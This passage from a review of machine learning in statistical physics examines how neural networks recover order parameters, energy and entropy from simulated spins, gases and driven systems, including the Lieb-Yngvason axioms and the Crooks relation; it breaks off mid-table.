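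They also measured how the magnetization vanishes near the transition. In theory, it falls in proportion to the distance from the transition temperature raised to the power 0.125. Configurations from the machine trained without a field gave a power of 0.126. The agreement is probably partly luck, because the average size of the magnetization never reaches zero on such a small grid. The constant multiplying the power was 0.93, about 16% below the exact value for a large grid.

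### Reducing a classifier to a formula

A classifier has the simpler task of deciding whether a configuration belongs to the ordered or the disordered phase. In *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, Wetzel and Scherzer (2017) designed one whose decision rule people could write down. It applies the same small network to every patch of the grid, producing one number per patch. A middle layer averages these numbers, and the last part converts the average into a probability. By shrinking the patches, the researchers could see which information the classifier needed.

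The network was trained on grids of 28 by 28 spins, with temperatures below 1.6 labelled as one phase and those above 2.9 as the other. Random guessing gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. On held-back data, the network scored 0.189 with patches of a single spin and about 0.0000001 with patches of two neighbouring spins. It scored 0.023 with a patch covering the whole grid, so using more than two neighbouring spins did not improve the classification.

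A spin s is either +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and any function of it reduces to a constant plus a multiple of s. Whatever the small network computes, the average of its output over single-spin patches is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the magnetization. Wetzel and Scherzer then plotted the classifier's output, before its conversion to a probability, against the size of the magnetization and found a straight line.

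For two spins s and t, the same argument leaves a constant, multiples of s and t, and a multiple of the product st. The single-spin terms could not explain the better performance, so the product had to matter most. A plot confirmed this: the plotted quantity was linear in the average product of neighbouring spins and had no clear relation to the magnetization. The product is +1 when two neighbours are the same and −1 when they are opposite, so its average is proportional to the negative of the energy per spin.

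The energy is the better guide because a cold magnet can have a small magnetization. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), which trains an image-recognition network on the same task, notes that a classifier can mislabel such ordered configurations if it ignores the energy. Suppose the left half of a 28 by 28 grid points up, the right half points down, and opposite edges count as neighbours. The magnetization is zero, as in a hot magnet, but only 56 of the 1,568 neighbouring pairs point in opposite directions, so the energy per spin is −1.86, close to the minimum.

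Wetzel and Scherzer describe deducing these quantities without prior knowledge. But the single-spin classifier could only have used the magnetization, so the choice of patch size determined that result in advance. The data do show that pairs work better and that larger patches are unnecessary.

The harder case was SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified theory of the strong nuclear force. The data are matrices on the links of a four-dimensional grid, each described by four numbers a, b, c and d. The order parameter is the Polyakov loop, which comes from multiplying the matrices along a line that runs in the time direction and closes on itself. The grid was two steps long in time, so the loop at each point of space is proportional to aa′ − bb′ − cc′ − dd′, where the primes mark the second matrix.

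The classifier identified the phases as well from patches two steps long in time and one point wide in space as it did from the whole grid, but with a single time step it did worse than guessing. Wetzel and Scherzer then cut each configuration into 512 of the two-step patches, trained a small network to classify single patches, and fitted its output with a 561-term polynomial. Four terms had coefficients of 7.38, −7.23, −7.30 and −7.46, and the other coefficients they print are below 0.3. Treating the differences in magnitude among the four as fitting errors gives the Polyakov loop.

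This is stronger evidence than the single-spin result because the patch allowed hundreds of other formulas. But two features of the simulation helped. With more time steps, the loop would be a product of more matrices, and a second-degree polynomial could not express it. The researchers also began every simulation from the same arrangement, and they acknowledge that, as a result, the simulation did not sample all configurations in one phase. In that phase, the average loop should be positive or negative equally often. Their simplified classifier adds up the patches, so it could not have told the phases apart if both signs had occurred, and the clean formula probably depended on this sampling flaw.

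### The randomized-gauge test

The magnetization of an ordinary Ising magnet is the average of the input, which a network can easily compute. Morishita and Todo (2021), in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, therefore disguised it by multiplying every configuration, site by site, by the same random pattern of +1s and −1s, which physicists call a gauge. A fully aligned magnet then looks random, and the ordinary magnetization is close to zero at every temperature.

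The physics stays the same if the interactions change to match the pattern. Where the pattern has opposite signs at two neighbouring sites, the spins there must now have lower energy when they are opposite. Each disguised configuration then has the same energy as the original, but the number of matching neighbours no longer measures that energy. The pattern can't be identified from a single configuration, so a network can learn it only from regularities across many.

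The two networks had to identify which of nine temperatures a 64 by 64 grid of spins came from. One was fully connected and reduced the grid to three weighted sums. The other was convolutional and scanned the grid in two-by-two blocks with eight filters, then applied separate weights to each filter's output at each position. Morishita and Todo averaged the results over 1,000 training runs, and also tried giving each half of the data its own pattern.

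| Network | Accuracy, ordinary magnet | One random pattern | Two random patterns | Its hidden numbers follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 21.3% | 21.5% | 18.6% | Magnetization |
| Convolutional | 95.7% | 94.2% | 89.4% | Energy |

Both networks passed the test, and the disguise hardly affected either. The fully connected network scored poorly from the start because eight of the nine temperatures were above the transition, where the magnetization is near zero and gives little information about temperature. Guessing would score 11%, and the best possible score was 99.2%.

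The weights show how the networks corrected for the random pattern. In the fully connected network, the signs of the weights followed the pattern, and Morishita and Todo could read it from them without error in more than 75% of runs. They also recovered which neighbouring spins tend to align from the convolutional network, again without error, in more than 90% of runs. With two patterns, the networks relied on the parts of the grid where the patterns matched.

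The two networks had the same data and labels but learned different quantities because their architectures differ. A weighted sum of spins can equal the magnetization, disguised or not, but not the energy, which is a sum of products of pairs of spins. The convolutional filters can respond to pairs. Having separate weights at each position also matters. Wetzel and Scherzer's classifier averages over the grid, which discards positions, so it would probably fail this test.

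### Thermodynamics already in the data

All these studies used simulated configurations sampled from the Boltzmann distribution at a chosen temperature. Kuroyanagi and Yuge avoided Monte Carlo data in their gas study because such data already contain thermodynamic quantities. A calculation in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2022) lets us determine how much of the networks' results this explains.

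They worked out the best possible answer for a classifier of phases, the one that a large enough network approaches with enough data and training. Given a configuration, it is the probability that the configuration came from the cold group rather than the hot one. Under the Boltzmann distribution these probabilities depend on the configuration only through its energy. If the cold group has a single temperature T₁ and the hot group a single temperature T₂, the logarithm of the odds in favour of cold is

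(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)E + constant.

The log odds that a configuration is hot are a linear function of its energy, and the free energies at the two temperatures fix the constant. With temperatures of 1.6 and 2.9, for example, each extra pair of neighboring spins that disagree raises the odds of hot by a factor of 1.75, wherever the pair is on the grid. The linear relationship that Wetzel and Scherzer found for pairs of spins is therefore close to what the sampling rule requires of any good classifier. The same applies to Morishita and Todo's convolutional network, since telling temperatures apart also depends only on the energy.

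The result is nontrivial despite this objection, because the networks received spins and labels, not the energy formula, and Morishita and Todo's networks had to work out thousands of individual interactions from statistics. However, the networks recovered the simulation's energy function, which belongs to the microscopic description. The labels supplied the temperature, and none of these studies tested for entropy or the second law.

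Arnold and Schäfer's calculation also implies that an ideal classifier can place the transition too low. Researchers usually train a classifier at the lowest and highest temperatures and take the transition to be where its average output changes most steeply in between. Near zero temperature all the spins agree, so the ideal classifier labels any configuration with even one flipped spin as hot. Its average output therefore follows the probability of drawing a perfectly aligned grid. On the 60 by 60 grid that Arnold and Schäfer studied, that probability is already down to about 30% at a temperature of 1, less than half the transition temperature. The larger the grid, the closer the classifier's estimate moves to zero.

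Earlier researchers had found the correct temperature this way because they used small networks and penalised large weights. Arnold and Schäfer reproduced this result with small networks, short training or strong penalties, but the estimate became wrong as they relaxed these limits. The correct answer thus came from the networks' inductive bias, which does not suit every system. In a related model, the Ising gauge theory, the ideal classifier finds the right temperature and a restricted network finds a wrong one.

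Another method, learning by confusion, still works without the bias. It trains a classifier for every possible dividing temperature and looks for the one with the highest accuracy. Even the ideal version finds the Ising transition on grids of various sizes. In the XY model, whose spins can point anywhere in a plane, it puts the transition temperature at about 1.0 instead of 0.89, because it finds the peak of the specific heat.

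### Training on other data

Training without Boltzmann samples tests the objection further. *Uncovering Magnetic Phases with Synthetic Data and Physics-Informed Training* (2025) describes a network trained on artificial patterns, some with all spins aligned, some with alternating spins, some with stripes and some random. Given Ising configurations at temperatures from 0 to 5, it classed the cold ones as aligned and the hot ones as random, and rarely classed any as alternating or striped. Telling order from disorder therefore does not require sampling at a set temperature. But the researchers chose the list of phases themselves, which is a larger built-in assumption than the sampling.

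A magnet driven by changing fields has no equilibrium distribution to sample. In *Learning about learning about many-body physics*, Zhong, Gold and colleagues (2021) simulated a spin glass of 256 spins, a magnet with random interactions between its spins. They applied fields from a fixed set in random order, and over time the spins settled into arrangements that absorbed less work from the fields. A variational autoencoder trained without labels, the kind of network SciNet is based on, then compressed each final configuration into two numbers.

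The power the spins absorbed grew along a diagonal of the plane of the two latent variables, and the magnetization grew outwards from the centre. Neither variable equals a thermodynamic quantity. Zhong and colleagues report the match as a pattern in coloured plots, without a fitted formula, which is correlation, the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. They suggest that such variables might describe matter far from equilibrium better than the traditional ones.

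Their main evidence is a test of identifying which of five sets of fields the spins had been exposed to. Classification based on the compressed numbers was right almost every time, while classification based on absorbed power was right about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The gap partly reflects how much information each method had, since the network received all 256 spins and absorbed power is a single number. The two methods did about equally well at telling familiar fields from new ones. The simulation also used a set temperature in the rule for flipping spins, so the objection partly applies to these data too.

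The most recent study, *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026), uses measured rather than simulated snapshots, taken from arrays of Rydberg atoms that behave like small quantum magnets. Lasers and fields changed the arrays gradually, and the measured states were noisy and out of equilibrium, so energy had not been built into the data through a Boltzmann formula.

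Cybiński and colleagues' network extends Wetzel and Scherzer's idea by using patches of several shapes at once. A penalty, higher for larger patches, switches off those that do not help. The penalty is necessary because several networks with different patches classify equally well. Like the length penalty in symbolic regression, it selects the simplest description that fits. They also proved that the average of any function of a patch is a weighted sum of average products of its spins, correcting a minor error in the earlier argument.

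Cybiński and colleagues located the main change in each experiment with methods that need no labels, then trained the network to tell snapshots taken before the change from those taken after. For an array imitating the XY model, three patches stayed active. One measured the magnetization along one axis, and the other two measured how spins along another axis agree with nearby spins. Together they classified 93.5% of snapshots correctly.

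For the array imitating the Ising model, the network needed only a single-spin patch. It classified each snapshot by whether the magnetization was above or below 0.387, and it was right for 99.1% of snapshots. But the atoms in this array repel one another when excited, so the ordered phase has alternating spins, and its order parameter is the difference between the magnetizations of the two interleaved halves of the grid. The label-free methods had located a change that came before the phase transition, when the spins left the uniform state in which the experimenters had prepared them. Magnetization was the right quantity for identifying that earlier change.

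## A network trained on a simulated gas

None of the magnet studies tested for entropy or the second law, but Kuroyanagi and Yuge did. They trained a network to pick the later of two pictures of a simulated gas, then checked its answers against the axioms from which Lieb and Yngvason derive entropy. Theirs is the most direct claim that a network has learned thermodynamic laws from particles. The strength of this claim depends partly on what those axioms can establish.

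### The axioms

Lieb and Yngvason start from a list of which equilibrium states are adiabatically accessible from which. The states may belong to compound systems, which are two or more systems side by side that can interact for a while. They may also belong to scaled copies, such as half a gram of hydrogen at the same temperature and pressure as a full gram. Lieb and Yngvason (1997), in *A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, assume six things about the list:

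- Reflexivity: every state is accessible from itself.
- Transitivity: if X can become Y and Y can become Z, then X can become Z.
- Consistency: if X can become Y and X′ can become Y′, then X and X′ side by side can become Y and Y′ side by side.
- Scaling: if X can become Y, then half as much of X can become half as much of Y, and the same goes for any other fraction or multiple.
- Splitting and recombination: dividing a system with a partition, or removing the partition again, makes no difference to what it can become.
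- Stability: a grain of dust makes no difference either. If X can become Y with the help of changes in an arbitrarily small amount of something else, it can become Y without that help.

They also need the comparison hypothesis, which says that for any two states of the same system, at least one is accessible from the other. One gram and two grams of hydrogen count as different systems, and neither can become the other. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* notes that the hypothesis has a lower status than the axioms but calls the resulting theorem "true progress". Instead of assuming the hypothesis, Lieb and Yngvason derive it from further axioms, mainly about pressure and thermal contact, which bring the total to 15.

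They construct entropy from these assumptions. They choose two reference states of a system, X₀ and X₁, such that X₀ can become X₁ but not the reverse. The entropy of any other state X is the largest fraction λ for which the substance can reach X when λ of it starts in state X₁ and the rest, beside it, starts in state X₀.

Suppose the system is a mole of dilute monatomic gas at a fixed volume, with X₀ at 300 kelvin and X₁ at 600. An engine running between half a mole at each temperature can lift a weight and leave the full mole at 424 kelvin. Lowering the weight can reverse the process, so the gas at 424 kelvin has an entropy of exactly ½ on this scale. If heat instead flows directly between the two halves, they settle at 450 kelvin without lifting a weight. That state has an entropy of 0.58, and no adiabatic process can return it to the two halves at their original temperatures.

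The same example shows why the entropy is unique up to an affine transformation. Any other function that adds up over compound systems and correctly predicts which of them can become which must give the gas at 424 kelvin and the two halves equal totals, because each can become the other. Its value at 424 kelvin must therefore lie halfway between its values at 300 and 600 kelvin. Every other state likewise sits at some fraction of the way between the reference states X₀ and X₁, or beyond them. The function's values at X₀ and X₁ therefore determine all the others, just as the freezing and boiling points of water determine a temperature scale.

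### Fixing an order and fixing a quantity

This argument depends on compound states, because the order of single states constrains entropy much less. For a gas at fixed volume, temperature and its square both put single states in the same order as entropy does, and the difference appears only when samples are combined. The two half-moles have an average temperature of 450 kelvin, so anyone who used temperature in place of entropy would wrongly conclude that they cannot become a gas at 424 kelvin, which an engine can produce. Any increasing function of entropy orders single states correctly, but only the affine ones also order compounds correctly when the values are added.

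In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason prove that comparing pairs of equal-sized samples is enough to determine the entropy scale up to an affine transformation, as long as the entropy takes every value in some range. Without that condition, the comparisons may not be enough. In a system with only three states, for example, entropies of 0, 1 and 3 would put all the pairs in the same order as entropies of 0, 1 and 4, but these two scales are not affine transformations of each other. Lieb and Yngvason also prove that for a system described by one energy and some mechanical variables, such as volume, the order of single states is enough if one also knows which states have the same temperature. The missing information can therefore come from combining samples or from thermal contact, but a learner that sees only single, insulated samples gets neither.

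The axioms also leave open which way entropy changes. Marsland, Brown and Valente (2014), in *Ambiguities in order-theoretic formulations of thermodynamics*, point out that Lieb and Yngvason's theorem holds equally well if entropy is replaced by its negative, which never increases. Constantin Carathéodory's 1909 theory, on which Lieb and Yngvason built, had a similar ambiguity, which he said a single experiment would settle. Marsland and colleagues ask which direction of time such an experiment would use as its reference. They answer with the separate principle that an isolated system settles into equilibrium by itself and stays there.

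### The simulation and the network

Kuroyanagi and Yuge simulated a two-dimensional gas of 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 discs, each with a radius of 1, in a box measuring 300 by 300. Overlapping discs repel one another so strongly that a typical collision presses them together by only about 1% of their radius. The right-hand wall is a piston. Neither the walls nor the piston can store heat, and the simulation has no thermostat, so every process is adiabatic.

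Each run starts with discs at random positions, with velocities drawn from the distribution of a gas in equilibrium at temperature T₀. Energies are in units of kT₀, and the discs' average starting speed is about 1.25. The piston pushes inwards in 1 to 20 steps, pausing after each one, until the gas occupies half the box. It then withdraws in the same way, and completes this cycle three times. The piston moves at a speed of 0.1 or 0.5, and its speed and step size can differ between pushing and pulling. The researchers simulated 448 runs with different combinations of these settings.

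Near the end of each pause, when the gas has settled, the program records a clip of five pictures, one time unit apart. At the final resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, a disc is less than two pixels wide, and at the starting temperature it moves about one pixel between pictures. The clip therefore shows the discs' positions and, roughly, their speeds.

The network consists of two identical copies that share the same weights. Each copy receives one clip and outputs one number, s. Its first five layers divide the picture into an eight-by-eight grid of separate patches and compute 128 numbers for each patch, and the last layers combine these into s. The probability that the second clip came later is

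p = 1/(1 + e^−(s₂ − s₁)),

so equal numbers give 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Both clips in a pair come from the same run and therefore show the same number of discs. Kuroyanagi and Yuge trained the network on 336 runs, used 56 to monitor the training and tested it on the other 56. They also added rotated, mirrored and time-reversed copies of the training clips. A reversed clip shows every disc moving backwards but keeps its place in the order, which teaches the network to ignore the direction of motion and use only positions and speeds.

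On the test runs, the network picked the later clip 95.3% of the time, with an average cross-entropy of 0.104. Many of its errors probably involve clips separated only by slow steps, during which the entropy hardly changes.

### What the network must work out

With 1,000 discs, the area per disc, v, is 90 when the box is fully open and 45 when the piston has halved it. No disc's centre can come within a distance of 2 of another's, which rules out an area of 4π around each disc. Since two discs share each such restriction, the excluded area per disc is half of that, 2π or 6.28. For a gas like this, with repulsion but no attraction, the van der Waals equation gives the entropy

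S = Nk ln[u(v − 6.28)] + constant,

where u is the energy per disc.

A very slow compression keeps S constant, so u rises by a factor of (90 − 6.28)/(45 − 6.28) = 2.16. A faster piston hits the discs harder and raises u more. If u rises by a factor of 2.3, the compression increases S by 1,000 k ln(2.3/2.16), or about 62 k. If the piston then withdraws very slowly, u falls by a factor of 2.16 and ends about 6% above its starting value.

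Two clips of the fully open box are therefore easy to order, because the later gas has faster discs. Clips at different volumes are harder to order, because the compressed gas always has faster discs than the expanded gas, whichever came first. The network has to determine whether they are faster by more than a factor of 2.16. A network that relied on energy alone would get every expansion wrong, because the gas loses energy as it pushes the piston out.

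### Testing the axioms

Kuroyanagi and Yuge defined clip X as preceding clip Y if the network gives Y the higher number. They then used the test runs to check whether this order obeys the six axioms.

| Axiom | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Repeat a run from different microscopic starting conditions and compare the two numbers | R² = 0.995 |
| Transitivity | None needed | Follows from the design |
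| Consistency | Paste two half-box gases into one picture | 99.95% agreement |
| Scaling | Blank out part of both pictures, leaving 50% to 90% | 94.2% agreement |
| Splitting and recombination | Insert a wall and continue the simulation, then remove it | R² = 0.995 for each step |
| Stability | Embed a small piece of another gas in each picture | Agreement approaches 100% as the piece shrinks |

The agreement rates measure how consistent the network's rankings are with one another. To test the property called consistency, for example, the researchers took cases in which the network ranked Y above X and Y′ above X′, and counted how often it also ranked the combined picture of Y and Y′ above that of X and X′.

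The ordering had to be transitive, because the network ranks clips by a single number. The comparison hypothesis also holds automatically, but for more pairs than it should. The network will rank a clip of 500 discs against a clip of 2,000, although neither gas can become the other.

The reflexivity test is more informative because it shows that s depends on the macrostate and hardly at all on where the individual discs are. R² compares the errors with the spread of all the values, so if s differs a lot between gases with different numbers of discs, the overall R² can be high even when the errors among gases with the same number of discs are sizeable.

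Scaling had the lowest score. Kuroyanagi and Yuge suggest that this is because blanking out part of a picture leaves a varying number of discs. Half of a picture of 1,000 discs contains 500, give or take about 16, so a masked pair may show gases of slightly different size, a comparison the network never had to make in training. The near-perfect score for consistency may be partly due to the architecture. Half of the box is exactly four patches wide, so the seam between two pasted gases should fall between patches, leaving only one gas in each patch.

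A more basic problem is that these tests can't distinguish entropy from other quantities. Lieb and Yngvason's theorem holds in both directions, so any quantity that adds up over compound systems and scales with their size gives an order that satisfies all six axioms. Total energy is one, so a network that ranked clips by energy would pass every test in the table, as would one that ranked them by minus the entropy. Only the 95.3% accuracy on the order of events rules these out, but high accuracy alone would not show that s is additive.

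### The straight line

Accuracy also doesn't determine the scale of s, since the cube of s would order every pair the same way, so the comparison with the known entropy is the most informative result. For each number of discs, Kuroyanagi and Yuge plotted s against N ln[u(v − 2π)], with u and v taken from the simulation, and got a straight line. Gases with the same entropy get nearly the same s even when their energies and volumes are very different, and equal changes in entropy correspond to equal changes in s.

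The lines for the four particle numbers have different constants, and the researchers multiplied and shifted s separately for each group to bring all four onto one line. The shifts are expected because both clips in a training pair show the same number of discs, so anything that depends only on that number cancels when the network subtracts s₁ from s₂. Lieb and Yngvason's theory allows such shifts between systems that cannot become one another, although the shifts for different amounts of one substance should grow in proportion to the amount. The different multipliers depart further from the theory, in which thermal contact calibrates all systems against each other and leaves a single multiplier. The network had no data on gases in contact, so it produced a separate entropy scale for each particle number.

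Kuroyanagi and Yuge also tested additivity. They made a compound picture from a fraction λ of one gas and 1 − λ of another with the same number of discs, and compared its s with λs(X) + (1 − λ)s(Y), for λ from 0.2 to 0.8. The R² was 0.977. The property they tested is close to the condition that makes entropy unique, and the cube of the entropy would not satisfy it if the entropies differed widely. The network had trained only on uniform gases, not on pictures with a different gas on each side.

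The researchers conclude that s is "an extensive and additive quantity", but the test supports only part of that. The compound always has about as many discs as X and Y each do, so it stays on one of the four scales. The calculation multiplies s(X) by λ instead of using the network's number for the smaller gas on its own. Nobody has shown that the network gives twice as much gas twice the number, and the separate lines suggest that it does not without rescaling. The compounds were also pasted together, and no run had a hot gas and a cold gas exchange energy through a wall, which would have shown whether the network's order for compounds matches how compounds really behave.

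The straight lines would be more convincing if other formulas had been tried and had failed, but Kuroyanagi and Yuge report no such comparison and give no R² for the lines. They took the excluded area of 2π from theory rather than fitting it to the network's numbers. The obvious alternative is the ideal-gas entropy, Nk ln(uv), which ignores the size of the discs. When 1,000 discs expand very slowly from half the box to the full box, the true entropy stays constant, but the ideal-gas formula gives a fall of 78 k. This is more than the 62 k created by the fast compression, so the two formulas should be easy to tell apart. With 2,000 discs, the difference between them is about 350 k. If the network's numbers followed a line only for an excluded area near 2π, this would be strong evidence that it had learned the effect of the discs' size from the order of events alone.

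The training data do contain this information. A network that used the ideal-gas formula would put a slow expansion in the wrong order whenever the expansion created less than 78 k of entropy. The slow runs are essential because, if every stroke created a lot of entropy, many different formulas would rank the clips correctly, and the labels would not determine even the ordering by entropy. The slowest piston still moves at about a twelfth of the average disc's starting speed, so the labels leave some freedom in the formula.

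The van der Waals formula is an approximation that overestimates the pressure of hard discs by 2 or 3% at the highest density in the simulations, so a perfect network should depart slightly from the line.

### Does the loss function make the line straight?

The labels fix only an order, so something else must have made the relation straight. One candidate is the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. For a pair that the network orders correctly with a difference d between its two numbers, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^−d), which is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.05 when d is 3, and 0.00005 when d is 10. The error for pairs far apart in entropy is close to zero whether d is 10 or 50, so these pairs have little influence on the shape of s.

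Pairs of gases with similar entropy matter more. Speeds appear in the network's input only as small shifts of blurred dots, so the network can only estimate each gas's entropy and will sometimes get the order wrong. The loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability matches how often it is right. If it is right 73% of the time for pairs with a certain estimated gap in entropy, the loss for those pairs is lowest when their values of s differ by 1.

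If the estimates are equally uncertain at all entropies, and small steps in entropy are equally common everywhere, then a given entropy gap always calls for the same confidence and so the same difference in s. This makes s a linear function of the entropy. If the estimates were less certain for hot gases, s would rise more slowly there and the line would bend. The logarithm in the entropy formula may help keep the uncertainty even, since a 2% error in the energy shifts the logarithm by the same amount whether the gas is hot or cold.

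On this account, the straight line depends on the mixture of runs and the quality of the pictures as well as on thermodynamics. The account would also help explain why the multiplier changes with the number of discs, because random errors in the total entropy grow with the size of the gas. The architecture may also contribute. The network processes its patches separately before combining them, which makes additive quantities easy to compute, and the entropy of a dilute gas is nearly a sum over patches.

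These explanations are untested. Kuroyanagi and Yuge do not discuss why the relation is straight, and they trained with a single loss function. Retraining with a different loss, or with the slow steps concentrated among the cold gases, would show whether the relation stays straight. Seif and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether whole recordings of small systems run forwards or backwards, and theory ties the output of those classifiers to a physical quantity. There is no such result for pairs of clips from a gas.

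### What the researchers put in

Kuroyanagi and Yuge describe the training as "without prior knowledge of thermodynamics". The network received no energies, temperatures or entropies, and no formula that relates them. But the setup had built-in assumptions. Besides using the insulated box, the labels and the single number per clip, the researchers recorded the gas only after it had settled, so each clip shows an equilibrium state. The starting velocities also follow an equilibrium distribution, although this probably matters little, because collisions would soon have produced that distribution anyway.

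The network learned that the order of events in an insulated gas follows a single function of its macrostate, but the training labels determined that this function increases towards the future. If the researchers had swapped the labels, the same training would have produced minus the entropy, and the network would have passed the same six tests. Marsland and colleagues found this ambiguity in the axioms.

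The network had to learn the function from pictures and the order of events. For each of four particle numbers, its output depends on the energy and the free area per disc through their product, and hardly at all on microscopic details. Together with the additivity test, this is good evidence that the output equals the entropy up to an affine transformation within each group.

Kuroyanagi and Yuge suggest that this could lead to a new framework for statistical mechanics, because the network assigns an entropy after seeing one microstate, whereas Boltzmann's formula requires counting them. A simpler explanation for this gas is that, with hundreds of discs, a single clip is enough to estimate the number of discs, the volume and the average energy, which determine the entropy. The network does not need to count microstates because it can learn from the order of events during training which combinations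 of energy and volume come later.

### Limits and later work

The 56 test runs have the same box, disc size, particle numbers and piston speeds as the training runs, so they show that the network works for new runs of this kind but don't test whether it transfers to other conditions. A simple first test of transfer would be a gas of 750 or 4,000 discs in the same box. The four separate lines give no reason to expect that the network would place such a gas correctly.

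Kuroyanagi and Yuge leave for future work attracting particles, phase changes, systems out of equilibrium, vibrating crystal lattices and quantum systems. Their simulated discs never cover more than 14% of the area, and a gas of discs begins to order at roughly 70%.

The existing network might correctly rank a uniform gas of attracting particles without further training. In the van der Waals formula, attraction replaces u with u + a/v, where a is the strength of the attraction, and this sum is the kinetic energy per particle. To this accuracy, the gas therefore has the same entropy as a repelling gas with the same speeds and volume. A gas that has partly condensed into droplets would be a much harder test, because its density varies from place to place and the dense parts lie far outside the training data. Long-range forces would also challenge the axioms. Korbel notes that in strongly correlated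 or non-extensive systems, Boltzmann's entropy may have Lieb and Yngvason's properties only approximately, for very large sizes, or the description of the states may need extending.

*Machine Learning the H-theorem* (2025) simulates a gas of 1,000 hard discs whose velocities start far from their equilibrium distribution and approach it through collisions. Boltzmann's H, a quantity computed from the distribution of velocities, falls during this process, and minus H acts as an entropy. The twin network receives the velocities, but not the formula for H, and is trained to give generally higher numbers to later states. By design, its output does not depend on the order in which the discs are listed.

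The loss function is the same ln(1 + e^−d), applied after standardising the numbers, which deliberately fixes their scale so that it cannot collapse. According to the paper, further tests must show whether the learned number reflects a general property of relaxing gases or merely tracks progress along one particular path to equilibrium. The risk of merely tracking progress is greater here than in the piston experiment, because when a gas relaxes once, every quantity that changes steadily, including time itself, puts the moments in the right order. The piston takes the gas through the same volumes repeatedly, at different energies, which rules out many such substitutes.

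The nearest result on phase changes concerns solids. *Linking information entropy to atomistic thermodynamics by dynamically coarse-graining graph latent representations* (2026) describes EntroVAMP, a method that takes the representation inside a network that computes the forces between atoms, and uses it to group atomic arrangements into states according to how they change over time. Without fitting to entropy data, the method reproduced the entropy that calorimeters measure when silver iodide changes phase, and the observed sequence of crystal forms of the battery material Li₃PS₄. The gas study has no such comparison with laboratory measurements of real substances. But EntroVAMP calculates an information entropy from the states, so the researchers supplied the concept of entropy, and the network contributed the grouping of arrangements.

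*Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) builds more thermodynamics into its model. Its networks learn from the positions and velocities of particles and find hidden variables, which the paper calls entropic, that control friction and other energy losses. These variables are useful for predicting how groups of molecules move. But the architecture ensures that any trained model obeys the laws of thermodynamics, so the second law would hold in it whatever the data showed. In the piston experiment, by contrast, labels from a gas that broke the second law would have led the network to learn a different function, or none that could order the clips.

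## Telling forward from backward in simulated processes

Theory gives the exact answer for the forward-or-backward classifiers of Seif and colleagues, but not for the gas network. The best possible guess about a recording's direction depends only on the dissipated work.

### The guessing game

The system is in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T. In the forward process, an experimenter changes one setting, such as a magnetic field, from A to B on a fixed timetable. In the reverse process, the system starts in equilibrium at B and the experimenter runs the timetable backwards, ending at A. A recording of the reverse process, played backwards, also shows the setting going from A to B, so the timetable does not reveal which process was recorded. A player receives one of the two kinds of recording, chosen by a fair coin, and has to name the process it came from.

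The simplest example is a single spin whose energy is −kT/2 when it points along the field and +kT/2 when it points against it. In the forward process, the field flips from up to down, too fast for the spin to respond. The spin starts in an upward field, so it points up 73% of the time. In the reverse process, it starts in a downward field, so it points up 27% of the time. A player who receives a recording of an upward spin should therefore answer "forward", and will be right 73% of the time.

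The work leads to the same answer. An upward spin has energy −kT/2 before the flip and +kT/2 after it, so flipping the field takes kT of work. The free energy is the same for both field directions, so all of this work is dissipated. For a downward spin the work is −kT, and the better guess is "reverse". The work is therefore below the free-energy change in 27% of forward runs, although the average, 0.46 kT, is above it.

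### The best possible answer

Gavin Crooks showed in the late 1990s that the same rule holds for recordings of any length. He compared the probability of a recording in the forward process with the probability of the same events happening in the opposite order in the reverse process.

Both processes start in equilibrium, where a microstate of energy E has probability e^((F − E)/kT) and F is the free energy. The forward process starts at one end of the recording and the reverse process at the other, so the ratio of the starting probabilities is e^((ΔE − ΔF)/kT), where ΔE and ΔF are the changes in energy and free energy over the recording. In between, the system exchanges heat with its surroundings. The probability of a step in which it absorbs heat q is e^(−q/kT) times that of the opposite step, which gives a factor of e^(−Q/kT) for the total heat Q. The energy change is the work plus the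 heat, ΔE = W + Q, so multiplying the two factors cancels the heat and leaves

probability in forward process / probability in reverse process = e^((W − ΔF)/kT).

This is the Crooks relation. Because the coin is fair, the ratio is also the odds that the recording is a forward one, which means that

P(forward) = 1/(1 + e^(−(W − ΔF)/kT)).

The probability that a recording runs forward is 50% if the dissipated work is zero, 73% if it is 1 kT, and 95% if it is 3 kT. Nothing else in the recording helps someone guessing its direction.

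### Why training leads to this formula

As with the gas network, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true frequency. If 73% of the recordings of a certain kind are forward, the average cross-entropy is 0.70 when the network outputs 0.9 and 0.58 when it outputs 0.73. A flexible enough network with enough data must therefore approach the Crooks formula.

Most classifiers, like the gas network, convert a score z into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For this to match the formula above, z must approach (W − ΔF)/kT, the dissipated work in units of kT. *Identifying nonequilibrium degrees of freedom in high-dimensional stochastic systems* (Ji, Raj and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding result for steadily driven systems. With unlimited data, the ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward probability.

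The last step of such a classifier has the same mathematical form as the Crooks formula, which could make the match too easy. Seif and colleagues therefore replaced it with a bell curve and with a squared sine, and added a hidden layer. The outputs still approximated the theoretical probability, though less closely, so the agreement does not depend on that one function.

### Results against the theoretical limit

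The first simulated system was a small particle in a liquid, held by a trap that moves at constant speed. The particle usually lags behind the trap in forward recordings and runs ahead of it in backward ones. The work at each moment is proportional to the lag, so the total work is a weighted sum of the recorded positions, plus a constant. Logistic regression, a classifier that computes its score in the same form, can calculate the work exactly. It classified 84% of the recordings correctly, the theoretical limit. Since the work in this system follows a bell curve, that limit corresponds to an average dissipated work of about 2 kT.

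The other two systems were rings of ten spins. In one, the field reversed from up to down while the coupling between neighbours stayed fixed. In the other, the field stayed fixed while the coupling changed from favouring neighbours that point in opposite directions to favouring neighbours that point the same way. In both, the changing quantity went from 20 to −20 in units of the fixed one, and the table gives temperatures in the same units.

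| Process | Temperature | Theoretical limit | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing field | 10 | 81% | 80% | – |
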